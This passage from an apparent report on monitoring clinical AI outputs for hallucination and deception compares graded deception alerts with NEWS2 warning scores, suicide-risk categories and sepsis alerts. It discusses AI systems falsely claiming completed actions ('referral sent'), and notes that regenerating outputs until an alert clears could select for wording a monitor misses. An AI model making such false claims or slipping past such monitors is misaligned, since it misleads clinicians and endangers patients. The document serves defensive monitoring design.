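Omissions were more common than hallucinations, at 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors judged only 17% of them major, but those 286 major omissions were still more than three times the number of major hallucinations. Judges who grade only the wording of a note, as Doshi's do, would miss omissions.

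The hallucination rate also depends on the instructions that GPT-4 received. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups with 25 notes each. One set-up, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI and were improving its software.

Grading can also change how models compare. In the orthodontic audit by Allaf and Ozcan, Llama 3.3 had the highest hallucination rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, and much of the gap came from references. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer, and database searches found no record of 49% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and the searches found no record of 16%. When Allaf and Ozcan counted only answers that could change treatment, no two models differed reliably, though they caution that 100 questions were too few to show that the models are equally safe. A hospital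 choosing by the overall rate would still mostly be comparing how the models cite references.

Allaf and Ozcan assigned grades by type of error. An invented treatment protocol counted as a clinical error, an invented bracket system as a waste of staff time, and an untraceable reference as an obstacle to checking. This makes grading consistent, but the grades then depend partly on the questions asked. All but five of the answers that could change treatment were responses to questions containing something made up. Hallucinations of any kind were between 2.1 and 7.9 times as common as clinical ones, depending on which of six definitions of a clinical error was used.

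Similar labels can also mean different things. Asgari and colleagues use five levels of consequence and rate the death of one patient as "major", reserving "catastrophic" for harm to several patients. Doshi cites their framework as the source of the 0–5 scale but gives the top grade to a threat to a single patient's life. A hospital that combined ratings from the two scales would have to convert them first.

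### How far raters agree

Two raters can agree often just because most outputs are harmless. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Allaf and Ozcan report that two raters judged whether answers to questions with a false premise lacked any expression of doubt, and agreed on 44 of 50 answers, or 88%. About half the answers expressed no doubt, so chance alone would produce roughly 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore about (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.76.

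For three rarer types of error, including invented protocols, the raters agreed on all 50 answers (κ = 1.00). Each type occurred only three to six times, and Allaf and Ozcan warn that this agreement doesn't show the ratings would be reliable in a larger sample. If two raters agree on three cases out of three, their true rate of agreement on such cases could be as low as about 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

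Harm is harder to agree on than the presence of an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases to clinical AI systems, releasing the evidence in stages. They rated every decision for potential harm (0 to 3) and separately for clinical validity (0 to 2). An unjustified test may be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment may carry moderate risk, so the two ratings can differ. In cases from one Chinese hospital, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm.

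A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated half of all decisions as moderately or severely harmful, while clinicians rated 23.5% that way. Clinicians also rated 71% of the model's "severe" decisions as less harmful than the model did. A hospital that used this model to identify high-harm outputs would send its staff about twice as many as its own clinicians would choose.

The clinicians were not a reliable standard either. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on moderate or severe harm was low (κ = 0.16). The researchers had already selected all 50 as errors, so the cases were probably more alike than ordinary outputs, which tends to lower κ. The figure still suggests that one clinician's harm rating is a poor basis for an alert.

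The studies use different versions of the agreement statistic, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. In every version, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | Raters | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi, rubric study | Three language models | Doses | 0.71 |
| Doshi, rubric study | Three language models | Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
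| Doshi, rubric study | Three language models | High-alert medicines | 0.19 |
| Allaf and Ozcan | The two researchers | Whether unsourced figures were acceptable, wrong or impossible to judge | 0.81 |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | A language model against clinicians | Moderate or severe harm | 0.21 |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Ten annotators | Moderate or severe harm | 0.16 |

Agreement was highest where raters could point to something definite, such as a dose or a figure outside the accepted range. Doshi's judges differed greatly in how strictly they graded overconfidence, the category closest to deception. For the same Mistral-7B answers, the average overconfidence grade was 0.27 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.75 from Claude Haiku 3.5 and 1.07 from GPT-4o-mini. A threshold that works with one judge would therefore produce a very different number of alerts with another. Doshi was still comparing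 the grades with clinicians' ratings when the paper appeared.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues have a practical way of handling disagreement between annotators. Three annotators rate each decision, and the middle rating counts unless the highest and lowest harm ratings are at least two grades apart, in which case a senior physician decides. Ratings of 0, 0 and 3 would therefore go to the physician. Averaging them would give 1, which would make the decision look mildly risky and hide the disagreement. Rating every output this way would take too much time, but a hospital could rate a sample and use the results to check a language model's ratings.

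### Learning a continuous score from ordered grades

Ordered grades record that one output is worse than another, unlike the two labels in An and Tao's training data. Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2023), in *A generalized framework to predict continuous scores from medical ordinal labels*, compared several ways of turning such grades into a continuous score.

Suppose clinicians grade outputs for harm as none (0), mild (1), moderate (2) or severe (3). A standard classifier learns to give each grade a probability. If it gives an output probabilities of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, the score is the weighted average:

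(0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.7

An ordinal classifier instead estimates the probabilities that the harm is worse than none, worse than mild, and worse than moderate. For the same output, these would be 90%, 70% and 10%, which also add up to 1.7. The difference is in training, where the ordinal classifier incurs a larger penalty for mistaking severe harm for none than for moderate harm. A regression model predicts the grade directly as a number, without estimating probabilities.

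Hoebel and colleagues tested these methods on photographs of premature babies' retinas, knee X-rays and mammograms. They trained the models on broad grades and checked whether the scores ordered the images as a finer ranking did. For the retinas, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.84 for the standard classifier and 0.91 for the ordinal one. Both separated the most severe grade from the rest almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99. A model can therefore sort cases into broad groups well but order them less well, so a hospital should test both abilities.

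The ordinal method did no better than the standard classifier on the knee X-rays (correlations of 0.85 and 0.86, respectively). Averaging 50 slightly different predictions for each image helped more consistently, and raised the correlation to 0.94 for both methods on the retinal images.

Another method scores an image by its distance from ten images with the lowest grade, much as An and Tao use distance from safe reasoning. Its correlation with the finer ranking was 0.92 for mammograms and 0.88 for retinal images, so distance can track severity. But each task involves a single quantity that increases in one direction, such as the density of breast tissue. An AI output can cause harm through a wrong dose, false reassurance or a referral that nobody sent, and these may not lie on a single scale. Hoebel and colleagues did not test text, so a hospital would have to check whether the method ranks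 the hospital's AI outputs as clinicians do.

Averaging can also hide the possibility of severe harm. An output with equal chances of no harm and severe harm scores 1.5, and so does one with equal chances of mild and moderate harm. A hospital would want someone to check the first output sooner. To distinguish the two, it could keep the probability that the harm is worse than moderate, which is the answer to the last yes-or-no question, alongside the average.

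### Deception probability and harm on a grid

Asgari and colleagues assess risk on a grid of an error's likelihood against its consequence. They measure likelihood as the frequency of an error across a set of notes. For a single output, the equivalent is the calibrated probability that it is deceptive. The cut-offs would need changing, because the current ones count anything from 10% to 60% as medium, which would include even the imaginary hospital's high band, where one output in three was deceptive.

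Raters have to assume that the doubtful claim is false when they rate its harm. "Interactions checked" does no harm if someone has checked them, so the rater considers what could happen to the patient if nobody had checked and the doctor relied on the statement.

The grid below places four outputs by invented probabilities and harm ratings, with mild harm counted as 1 and severe harm as 3.

| Harm if the claim is false and someone acts on it | Deception unlikely | Deception likely |
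|---|---|---|
| Severe (3) | Medication summary for a patient on warfarin and ibuprofen, ending "interactions checked": 3% | Note saying "referral sent" for suspected cancer, with no entry in the referral log: 70% |
| Mild (1) | Letter confirming a clinic's opening hours: 0.1% | Promise to remind a patient to take a vitamin tablet, from software without a reminder function: 90% |

Multiplying probability by harm gives each output a single score. The referral note scores 2.1, the vitamin reminder 0.9, the medication summary 0.09 and the letter 0.001. The vitamin reminder scores ten times as high as the medication summary, even though the summary could lead to a serious bleed.

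The ranking depends on treating severe harm as three times as bad as mild harm, which an ordered scale does not justify. If severe harm counted as 100, the medication summary would score 3 and the vitamin reminder would stay at 0.9. Better weights would not fully solve the problem, because different outputs could still share a score. With the original weights, a score of 0.9 could mean a 90% chance of deception with mild consequences or a 30% chance with severe ones. Staff can correct the first output later in the day, but they need to check the second before anyone acts on it.

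## Early warning scores with low, medium and high bands

Hospital nurses convert vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, into an early warning score. The score's band (low, medium or high) determines who sees the patient and how urgently. This is the established practice closest in form to a graded deception alert, though it grades patients rather than software.

### How NEWS2 produces a level

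The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the version that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses for patients aged 16 and over. A nurse takes six measurements and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the total ranges from 0 to 20.

The table scores an invented patient on the day after bowel surgery.

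| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 per minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

No single reading is alarming, but a total of 6 is in the medium band. If an hour later the patient's pulse is 112 and she needs extra oxygen to keep her oxygen saturation at 95%, the total rises to 9, which is in the high band.

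The next table summarises the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017). The level names come from the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017).

| Score | Level | Repeat measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Low | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to measure more often or call for help |
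| 3 points for any one measurement | Low–medium | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Medium | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and requests an urgent assessment by someone trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | High | Continuously | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a transfer to a higher-dependency unit |

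The chart gives the urgency in words rather than minutes. The College asks each hospital to define how fast staff must respond, which staff must do so and how the hospital will guarantee cover day and night. The College also replaced the observation chart's original red, amber and green colours, which were not ideal for staff with red-green colour blindness. Designers of coloured deception alerts would face the same problem.

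The College chose the thresholds of 5 and 7 partly by weighing how well each total predicted death in hospital against how often patients reached it, because an oversensitive trigger would have overwhelmed staff. It also reports 30-day death rates for 2,003 patients who arrived at emergency departments with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rate was 5.5% for totals of 0–4, 11.3% for 5–6, 13.3% for 7–8 and 27.6% for 9 or more.

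Risk therefore rises with the score, but it barely changes at 7, the threshold for an emergency response. A threshold of 9 would separate these patients by risk more sharply, but it would also delay emergency assessment for those scoring 7 or 8, more than one in eight of whom died. Their death rate might have been higher without the treatment they received, so death rates alone are not enough to decide where to set the threshold.

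### One extreme reading

A patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings scores only 3 in total. The group that designed the score worried that staff would overlook such patients. The Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012) therefore assigned the same response to 3 points for one measurement as to a total of 5 or more.

The College changed this rule in 2017 after an analysis of a large set of patient records. Escalating care whenever one reading was extreme, as well as for totals of 5 or more, would have increased the workload by 40% and detected 3% more adverse outcomes. If 1,000 reviews had found 100 deteriorating patients, the rule would have added 400 reviews to find three more. One extreme reading still calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, but it is no longer treated as equivalent to a total of 5.

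Single readings would be a poor substitute for the total score. A patient could score 2 points each for breathing, oxygen saturation, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 12. That is far into the high band, even though no single reading is extreme. Some hospitals still rely on single readings. *When Nurses Worry* gives Australia's Between the Flags system as an example.

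Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues conclude in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* that simple systems with low thresholds are likely to be more effective than summed scores in electronic records. But they also credit a culture of patient safety and a sense of ownership among staff, which could improve results under either kind of system.

The College also says that concern about a patient always overrides the score, so a nurse who thinks a patient looks ill can call for an urgent review even if the total is 0.

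### How well the bands separate patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores in 362,926 hospital stays at seven US hospitals. The original NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are points systems, while eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are commercial AI models. The study defined deterioration as a transfer from a ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours of an observation.

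The scores use different scales, so the researchers took NEWS as the reference. A NEWS total of 5 or more flagged 51.5% of the observations that preceded a deterioration. For every other score, they set the moderate-risk threshold where sensitivity was closest to that figure. A better score then finds the same share of deteriorating patients with fewer false alerts.

The high-risk thresholds were set to match the specificity of a NEWS total of 7, which was 98.5%, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Specificity here is the share of patients who do not deteriorate whose scores stay below the threshold. For deceptive AI, it is the share of honest outputs that do. At the matched specificity, eCART's high-risk threshold identified 42.5% of the patients who deteriorated (its sensitivity), compared with 31.5% for NEWS and 24.2% for the Epic index.

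The last column below does not appear in the study. It follows from the published rates and covers only observations between the two thresholds.

| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, moderate threshold and above | Positive predictive value, high threshold and above | Positive predictive value, medium band alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | about 8% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | about 5% |
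| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | about 4% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | about 4% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | about 4% |

MEWS looks better at the moderate threshold than it should, because its coarse scale allowed a sensitivity of only 43.7%.

The published predictive value for a moderate threshold includes all the high scores, so it can mislead a hospital that uses three levels. Of 10,000 NEWS observations, about 600 scored 5 or more, and deterioration followed 57 of them (9.5%). About 180 of the 600 scored 7 or more, and deterioration followed 34 of those. That leaves about 420 observations in the medium band, of which 23 preceded a deterioration, so about 5% of medium alerts would be true, not 9.5%.

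The bands do separate patients by risk, however. The likelihood ratio for deterioration was about 21 for a high NEWS total and 5 for a medium one, so a high alert was much stronger evidence. The AgentDecept figures for false claims by AI agents showed the opposite pattern. A low NEWS total had a ratio of about 0.5, which only halves the odds of deterioration. Nearly half of the observations that preceded a deterioration had a total of 4 or less, so a low level does not rule it out.

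At the moderate threshold, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while missing only 66 more who deteriorated. A hospital might reasonably prefer eCART on those numbers, but Edelson and Churpek both reported royalties from a patent on it, and Edelson also reported equity in the company AgileMD.

The comparison may also have favoured eCART because clinicians could see the Rothman and Epic scores during the study, whereas the researchers calculated the others afterwards. If a visible alert led a doctor to prevent a deterioration, the alert would count as false. Edelson and colleagues found similar results in hospitals with and without alerts to mobile devices, which makes a large distortion less likely. They could not tell how many deteriorations staff had already noticed.

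### Whether the warnings change care

A score can accurately separate patients by risk and still not help them, because staff have to respond to it. The strongest evidence that a warning system can save lives comes from the CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

CONCERN predicts deterioration from changes in nurses' recorded behaviour. Nurses often check a patient more frequently when they are worried. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model produces hourly, easy-to-read risk scores and makes the nurses' concern visible to the whole care team.

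The researchers randomly assigned hospital units, rather than individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units in two healthcare systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial team reported that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%.

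The trial cannot show whether coloured risk levels had any effect of their own, because units with CONCERN received both the prediction and the display, and the other units received neither. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes the model as part of a tool designed to improve communication between nurses and doctors, so better communication could explain some of the benefit. Testing the colours would require another group of units whose staff saw the same prediction as a plain number or a single flag.

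An earlier trial, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, varied only whether staff saw the warning. An algorithm monitored 571 patients on eight medical units at one US hospital. The researchers sent the alerts for some patients to a rapid response team and hid the alerts for the others. Nearly the same proportion of each group was transferred to intensive care (17.8% and 18.2%). The trial was small, and a transfer can reflect good care as well as deterioration. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing staff a valid prediction will help.

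Slow responses may be part of the explanation. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* (Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) describes surgical patients at a London hospital who wore sensors that measured pulse, breathing and temperature every two minutes. When a reading stayed beyond its threshold for 10 minutes, staff received an alert on a mobile device. They took a median of 111 minutes to acknowledge an alert, and the longest delay was 2,146 minutes, or almost 36 hours.

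The 141 patients monitored with alerts generated only 78, so the number of alerts does not explain the delay. Staff recorded a response to 58 of them, and 13 of those responses were "no action taken". Iqbal and colleagues point to staff shortages, limited training and staff feeling that the system was extra work. They found no difference in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay compared with similar patients monitored without alerts. But the study ended early because of the COVID-19 pandemic and was too small to rule out a benefit.

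The alerts that staff found useful did not have the most extreme thresholds. The pulse and breathing thresholds were close to the readings that score 3 points in NEWS2, while the temperature threshold was a reading that scores 1.

| Alert | Responses recorded | Led to sepsis treatment or referral to a senior clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13 | 6 |
| Pulse | 9 | 2 |
| Breathing | 36 | 0 |

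The sensor's method of measuring breathing is prone to false alarms, which probably explains much of this difference. Staff who answer 36 breathing alerts without finding anyone who needs treatment would understandably be slow to answer the next one. But the study used only one kind of alert, so it does not show whether grading would have led to faster responses.

### What a hospital could copy for deception alerts

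The most useful feature of NEWS2 is that each level determines who responds, how urgently, and when the patient is checked again. A hospital could add the same instructions to a scheme of log entries, reviews and holds. For example, a medium alert on a medication summary might require a pharmacist to check the summary before the next dose.

A hold after a high alert would have to be automatic, because a doctor may read and act on an AI summary within minutes. If staff took 111 minutes to acknowledge an alert, the warfarin patient could already have received ibuprofen. A late response to a deteriorating patient, by contrast, can still help, because the patient may remain in danger for hours.

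An override for one extreme sign also makes sense. If a note reads "referral sent" but the referral log has no entry, someone should check the note even if the deception score is low. This sign is probably more specific than a fast pulse, which has many causes. But the College's experience suggests counting the extra reviews, and how many more deceptions staff find through them, before treating the override as urgently as a high score. Staff should also be able to ask for a review of any output they distrust, as nurses can for a patient with a low total.

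A score can also distort the care it is meant to guide. Some patients with chronic lung disease have a target oxygen saturation of 88–92%. Under the original NEWS rules, such a patient could score 3 points for a saturation that was right for them and 2 for the oxygen that maintained it. The College heard concerns that staff might give more oxygen to bring the score down, which can be dangerous for these patients. Similarly, staff using an AI system might regenerate a summary until the alert disappears, which could select for wording that the monitor misses. A hospital could guard against this by keeping the original output and its score.

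The College addressed this with a separate oxygen scale for these patients. A competent clinician decides when to use it and records the decision. Unusual but honest documents, such as genetics reports, might similarly need their own thresholds on a deception score and a named person responsible for approving those thresholds.

The standardisation of NEWS is harder to copy. Before NEWS, hospitals and even wards in the same hospital used different early warning scores, which the College considered potentially dangerous. A single national scale was possible because a pulse of 112 is the same heart rate in every hospital. The same deception score can mean different things for different monitors and AI systems, so hospitals would have to set the thresholds separately for each combination, though they could still agree on what staff must do at each level.

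Repeated measurement also gives early warning scores an advantage that deception monitors lack. In Edelson and colleagues' data, a NEWS total of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 51.5% for a single observation. But 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated reached that total at some point beforehand, because nurses kept measuring them. The drawback was that 31.8% of all patients reached it. A monitor may score a discharge letter only once, and running the request again would produce a new letter instead of remeasuring the original. The relevant figure for a monitor is therefore its sensitivity for a single output.

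Repeated measurements also reveal trends. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, divide a continuous score of concern about a patient into low (below 0.4), intermediate and high (0.6 or more). They argue that thresholds hide how long concern has been rising, because a score of 0.5 is intermediate whether it climbed for hours or just jumped there. Averaging each new reading with earlier ones reduced the largest hourly jump from an average of 0.38 to 0.13. All the patients were simulated, and the researchers do not claim that the method makes escalation decisions more accurate.

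A single AI output has no such history, but the system that wrote it does, and a hospital could track it by plotting the share of outputs in each band every week. If the medium share rose after a software update, the hospital would have a reason to investigate, even if no output had reached the high band.

Deterioration also usually becomes apparent. Researchers can count true and false alerts by checking routine records for whether a patient went to intensive care or died on the ward within 24 hours of an observation. These records are imperfect evidence because clinicians decide who is transferred, and the alert may have influenced that decision.

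Deception may leave no record. If the care robot promises a reminder and the patient remembers the tablet anyway, nobody learns that the promise was false. If the patient forgets, staff may attribute the missed dose to the patient. A hospital would therefore have to check a sample of outputs by hand, including some with low scores, to find deceptions that the monitor missed.

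## Suicide-risk categories that guidance advises against

Low, medium and high categories have a much worse reputation in mental health care than on hospital wards. Clinicians have long used checklists, scored scales or their own judgement to sort patients by suicide risk, and the category has often determined who gets treatment or closer observation. Guidance in England now advises against this practice.

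### The advice and its basis

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes clinical guidance for England, tells staff in *Self-harm* (2022) not to use "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or can go home. NICE asks mental health professionals to write a risk formulation instead, an account of what makes a particular person more or less safe. NICE last reviewed the guideline in August 2024 and intended no change to practice.

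NHS England's April 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, applies to all mental health practitioners in England. It says static risk categories are still widespread but calls them "unacceptable" because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It advises practitioners to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, for example that they are very concerned about a patient's safety today.

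NHS England also reports that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated low or no risk at their last contact. It takes this as proof that the categories do not work, but that depends on what share of all patients get the same rating. If 80% do, the rating does not help predict who will die. If 97% do, the other 3% account for 20% of the deaths, nearly seven times their share.

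There is little direct evidence for NICE's advice. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) found no studies that compared patients who had a risk assessment with patients who had none. The two studies it included compared assessments by different kinds of staff, such as nurses and psychiatrists, and mostly found no difference in repeat self-harm.

The committee therefore relied largely on its own experience. Members knew of treatments that services offered only to people with a high rating, and they worried that a fixed label could lead staff to miss new dangers. Surprisingly, given the lack of direct evidence, they decided not to call for more research, partly because they thought it unlikely to affect practice.

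### Why so many deaths fall in the lower category

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) gives better figures on accuracy, drawn from 37 studies covering 315,309 patients, 3,114 of whom died by suicide. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of lower-risk patients. The high-risk category included 56% of those who died by suicide and 21% of those who did not, so its likelihood ratio was about 2.7. The ratio for a high NEWS total was about 21.

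The table applies those two rates to 10,000 patients. It assumes that 2% die by suicide over five years, which roughly reproduces the published results.

| Category | Died by suicide | Did not | Share who died by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 112 | 2,058 | 5.2% |
| Lower risk | 88 | 7,742 | 1.1% |
| All patients | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

Patients rated lower-risk are about half as likely to die by suicide as the average patient. But nearly four in five patients are in that category, so it still includes 44% of the suicides. In the high-risk category, about 19 of every 20 patients do not die by suicide.

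A stricter threshold would shrink the high-risk category and move more of the deaths into the lower one. In a 1983 study of 4,800 psychiatric inpatients in Houston, Alex Pokorny found that more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of his high-risk predictions were wrong.

The problem gets worse over the short periods in which clinicians make decisions. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* (Large, Galletly and colleagues, 2017) converts a five-year suicide risk of 5.5% to about 1 in 4,700 per week. Even if some temporary factor raised that risk tenfold, staff would have to supervise almost 500 high-risk people for a week to prevent one death, assuming supervision always worked.

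These figures have limits because the results of the 37 studies varied widely, and Large and colleagues found signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished. But some high-risk patients may have survived because of the extra care they received, which would make the category look less accurate than it was.

Most of the studies divided patients into only two groups, which is a more important limit for graded alerts. Where a study reported several thresholds, Large and colleagues used just one. Their results therefore show how badly a single threshold can perform when the score is weak, but not whether adding a second would help or make things worse.

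The evidence on newer methods is mixed. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9 for a high-risk classification. These are well above 2.7, though stricter thresholds probably explain part of the difference. They also say that the algorithms classify more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. That implies a sensitivity below 50%, which matches only the lower end of the 45% to 82% range they report. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

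They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and much of their argument depends on prevalence. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a high-risk label would be right 17% of the time for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the prevalence is 2%, but 0.1% of the time in the general population, where it is 0.01%. At the imaginary hospital, where 0.2% of outputs are deceptive, an alert with the same likelihood ratio would be right about 2% of the time.

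### What a weak category can still do

Supporters of prediction models accept most of these numbers but dispute what follows from them. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, which presents a model for US veterans, discusses two objections, that false alarms expose many patients to intrusion or coercion and that clinicians may draw "false reassurance" from a low rating and deny treatment to someone who needs it. It responds by asking whether clinical evaluations are any more accurate. The question is fair because removing the categories leaves staff with their own judgement, which Large and colleagues' meta-analysis did not test.

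A second reply is that the accuracy a category needs depends on the response it triggers. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* rules out relying on such models to detain patients against their will, because most alarms are false and detention can do harm. But it suggests the models might be used to guide low-risk interventions. Some health systems already use them to prompt further assessment.

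*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* quantifies this argument using an economic study of US primary care. Helping flagged patients write a safety plan and following up by telephone would be cost-effective if as few as 0.07% of them, or about one in 1,400, were going to die by suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs more, so its threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500. Even a category that predicts suicide weakly could meet either threshold.

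This answers the objection about false alarms better than the one about false reassurance. Telephoning high-risk patients does not help the 88 people in the table who die after a lower-risk rating. Those people are no worse off as long as their usual care continues, but staff could harm them by taking the rating as a reason to do less. Spittal and colleagues avoid the problem by recommending that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for any risk factors that can change, and effective aftercare.

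### Which objections apply to deception alerts

Several of the objections are weaker when the score describes a document. Nobody is denied care because an AI output has a low rating, and a false high alert delays a summary rather than detaining a person. NHS England's point about changing impulses does not apply either, because an output stays the same once written.

Uncertainty about an AI's output is also easier to resolve than uncertainty about suicide. Large and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. They argue that most uncertainty about suicide is due to chance, so asking more questions helps little. When a note says "referral sent", the referral has already been sent or not, and a clerk can check the referral log to find out. False reasoning is harder to check, but it too has already happened. The poor record of suicide prediction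 therefore does not prove that deception monitors must stay weak.

Of the objections to suicide-risk categories, false reassurance applies most directly to graded alerts. If a low alert only creates a log entry, an output with a low score gets no extra check, and staff may read it less carefully than they would without a monitor.

If the imaginary hospital's monitor were as weak as the suicide categories, it would flag 56% of deceptive outputs and 21% of honest ones. Of 10,000 outputs a day, it would flag about 2,100, including 11 of the 20 deceptive ones, and would rate the other nine deceptive outputs low. A low rating would almost always be right, but mainly because deception is rare. About one in 900 low-rated outputs would be deceptive, compared with one in 500 of all outputs.

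Suppose also that without the monitor, staff would notice 30% of deceptive outputs, or six a day, during their ordinary reading. With the monitor, they have time to review 300 of the 2,100 flagged outputs, chosen at random, and a review always reveals any deception. They read the other flagged outputs as usual. The table gives daily averages.

| Outputs | Deceptive | Found if staff still read low-rated outputs as usual | Found if staff stop checking low-rated outputs |
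|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Flagged but not reviewed | 9.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Rated low | 8.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **7.1** | **4.5** |

The monitor helps slightly if staff keep reading outputs as before, but does harm if they stop checking low-rated ones or check them much less. If staff noticed fewer than about 17% of the deceptive outputs rated low, instead of 30%, the hospital would do better without the monitor.

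A hospital with a stronger monitor can better tolerate this kind of lapse. With the monitor in the first section, staff could review all 216 daily alerts and find 16 deceptive outputs, so the hospital would still benefit even if nobody checked the rest. The danger of a low label depends on how many deceptions the monitor misses, whether staff can keep up with the alerts, and how the label affects their reading.

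The suicide research offers little evidence on whether a low rating changes what clinicians do. Large and colleagues quote another team's warning that risk scales "may provide false reassurance", but their own figures show only how many people died after a lower-risk rating. A hospital could test the effect of a low label by planting known false statements in test documents and comparing how often staff notice them with and without the label.

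The share of events in the low band is not enough on its own to reject a scheme. NEWS has a similar share, but a low NEWS total mainly determines when a nurse next measures the patient, whereas an AI output with a low score may never be checked again.

The nearest equivalent to Spittal and colleagues' advice would be a basic check on every output, whatever its score. Software could compare each claim that an action was completed with the hospital's records. There is no equally easy check for false reasoning, so the hospital would still need to review a sample of low-rated outputs.

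Replacing the three levels with a binary flag would not remove the danger, because staff could take the absence of a flag to mean that an output is safe. An explicit "low" may reassure them more than a blank space, so a hospital could avoid the word and either show nothing for outputs below the first threshold or state that nobody has checked them. Above that threshold, an instruction with a deadline, such as to have a pharmacist check the output before the next dose, would be closer to NHS England's advice than the word "medium".

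## Sepsis alerts with one threshold and with two

Hospitals have tested sepsis prediction systems with one alert threshold and with two. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff when a patient's score crosses a single threshold. COMPOSER-LLM, developed at the University of California San Diego, has two thresholds, and a language model helps check the cases that fall between them before any alert goes out.

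### A single flag at the University of Michigan

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The table below is calculated from their published counts.

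| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 12.1% |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5.4% |
| All hospitalizations | 2,552 | 35,903 | 6.6% |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, lower than the 2.7 for a high suicide-risk rating. The AUROC was 0.63.

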